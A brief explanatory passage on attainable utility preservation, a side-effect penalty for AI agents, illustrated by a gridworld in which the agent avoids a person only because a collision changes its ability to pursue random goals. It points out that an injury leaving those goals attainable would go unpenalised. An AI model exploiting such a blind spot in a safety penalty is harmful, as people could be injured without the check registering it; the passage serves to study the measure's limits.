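Attainable utility preservation measures what the agent could achieve. In the gridworld, the agent avoided the person because a collision removed the person from the grid, which changed how well the agent could pursue its random goals. The agent would have received no penalty for an injury that left all those goals equally attainable.
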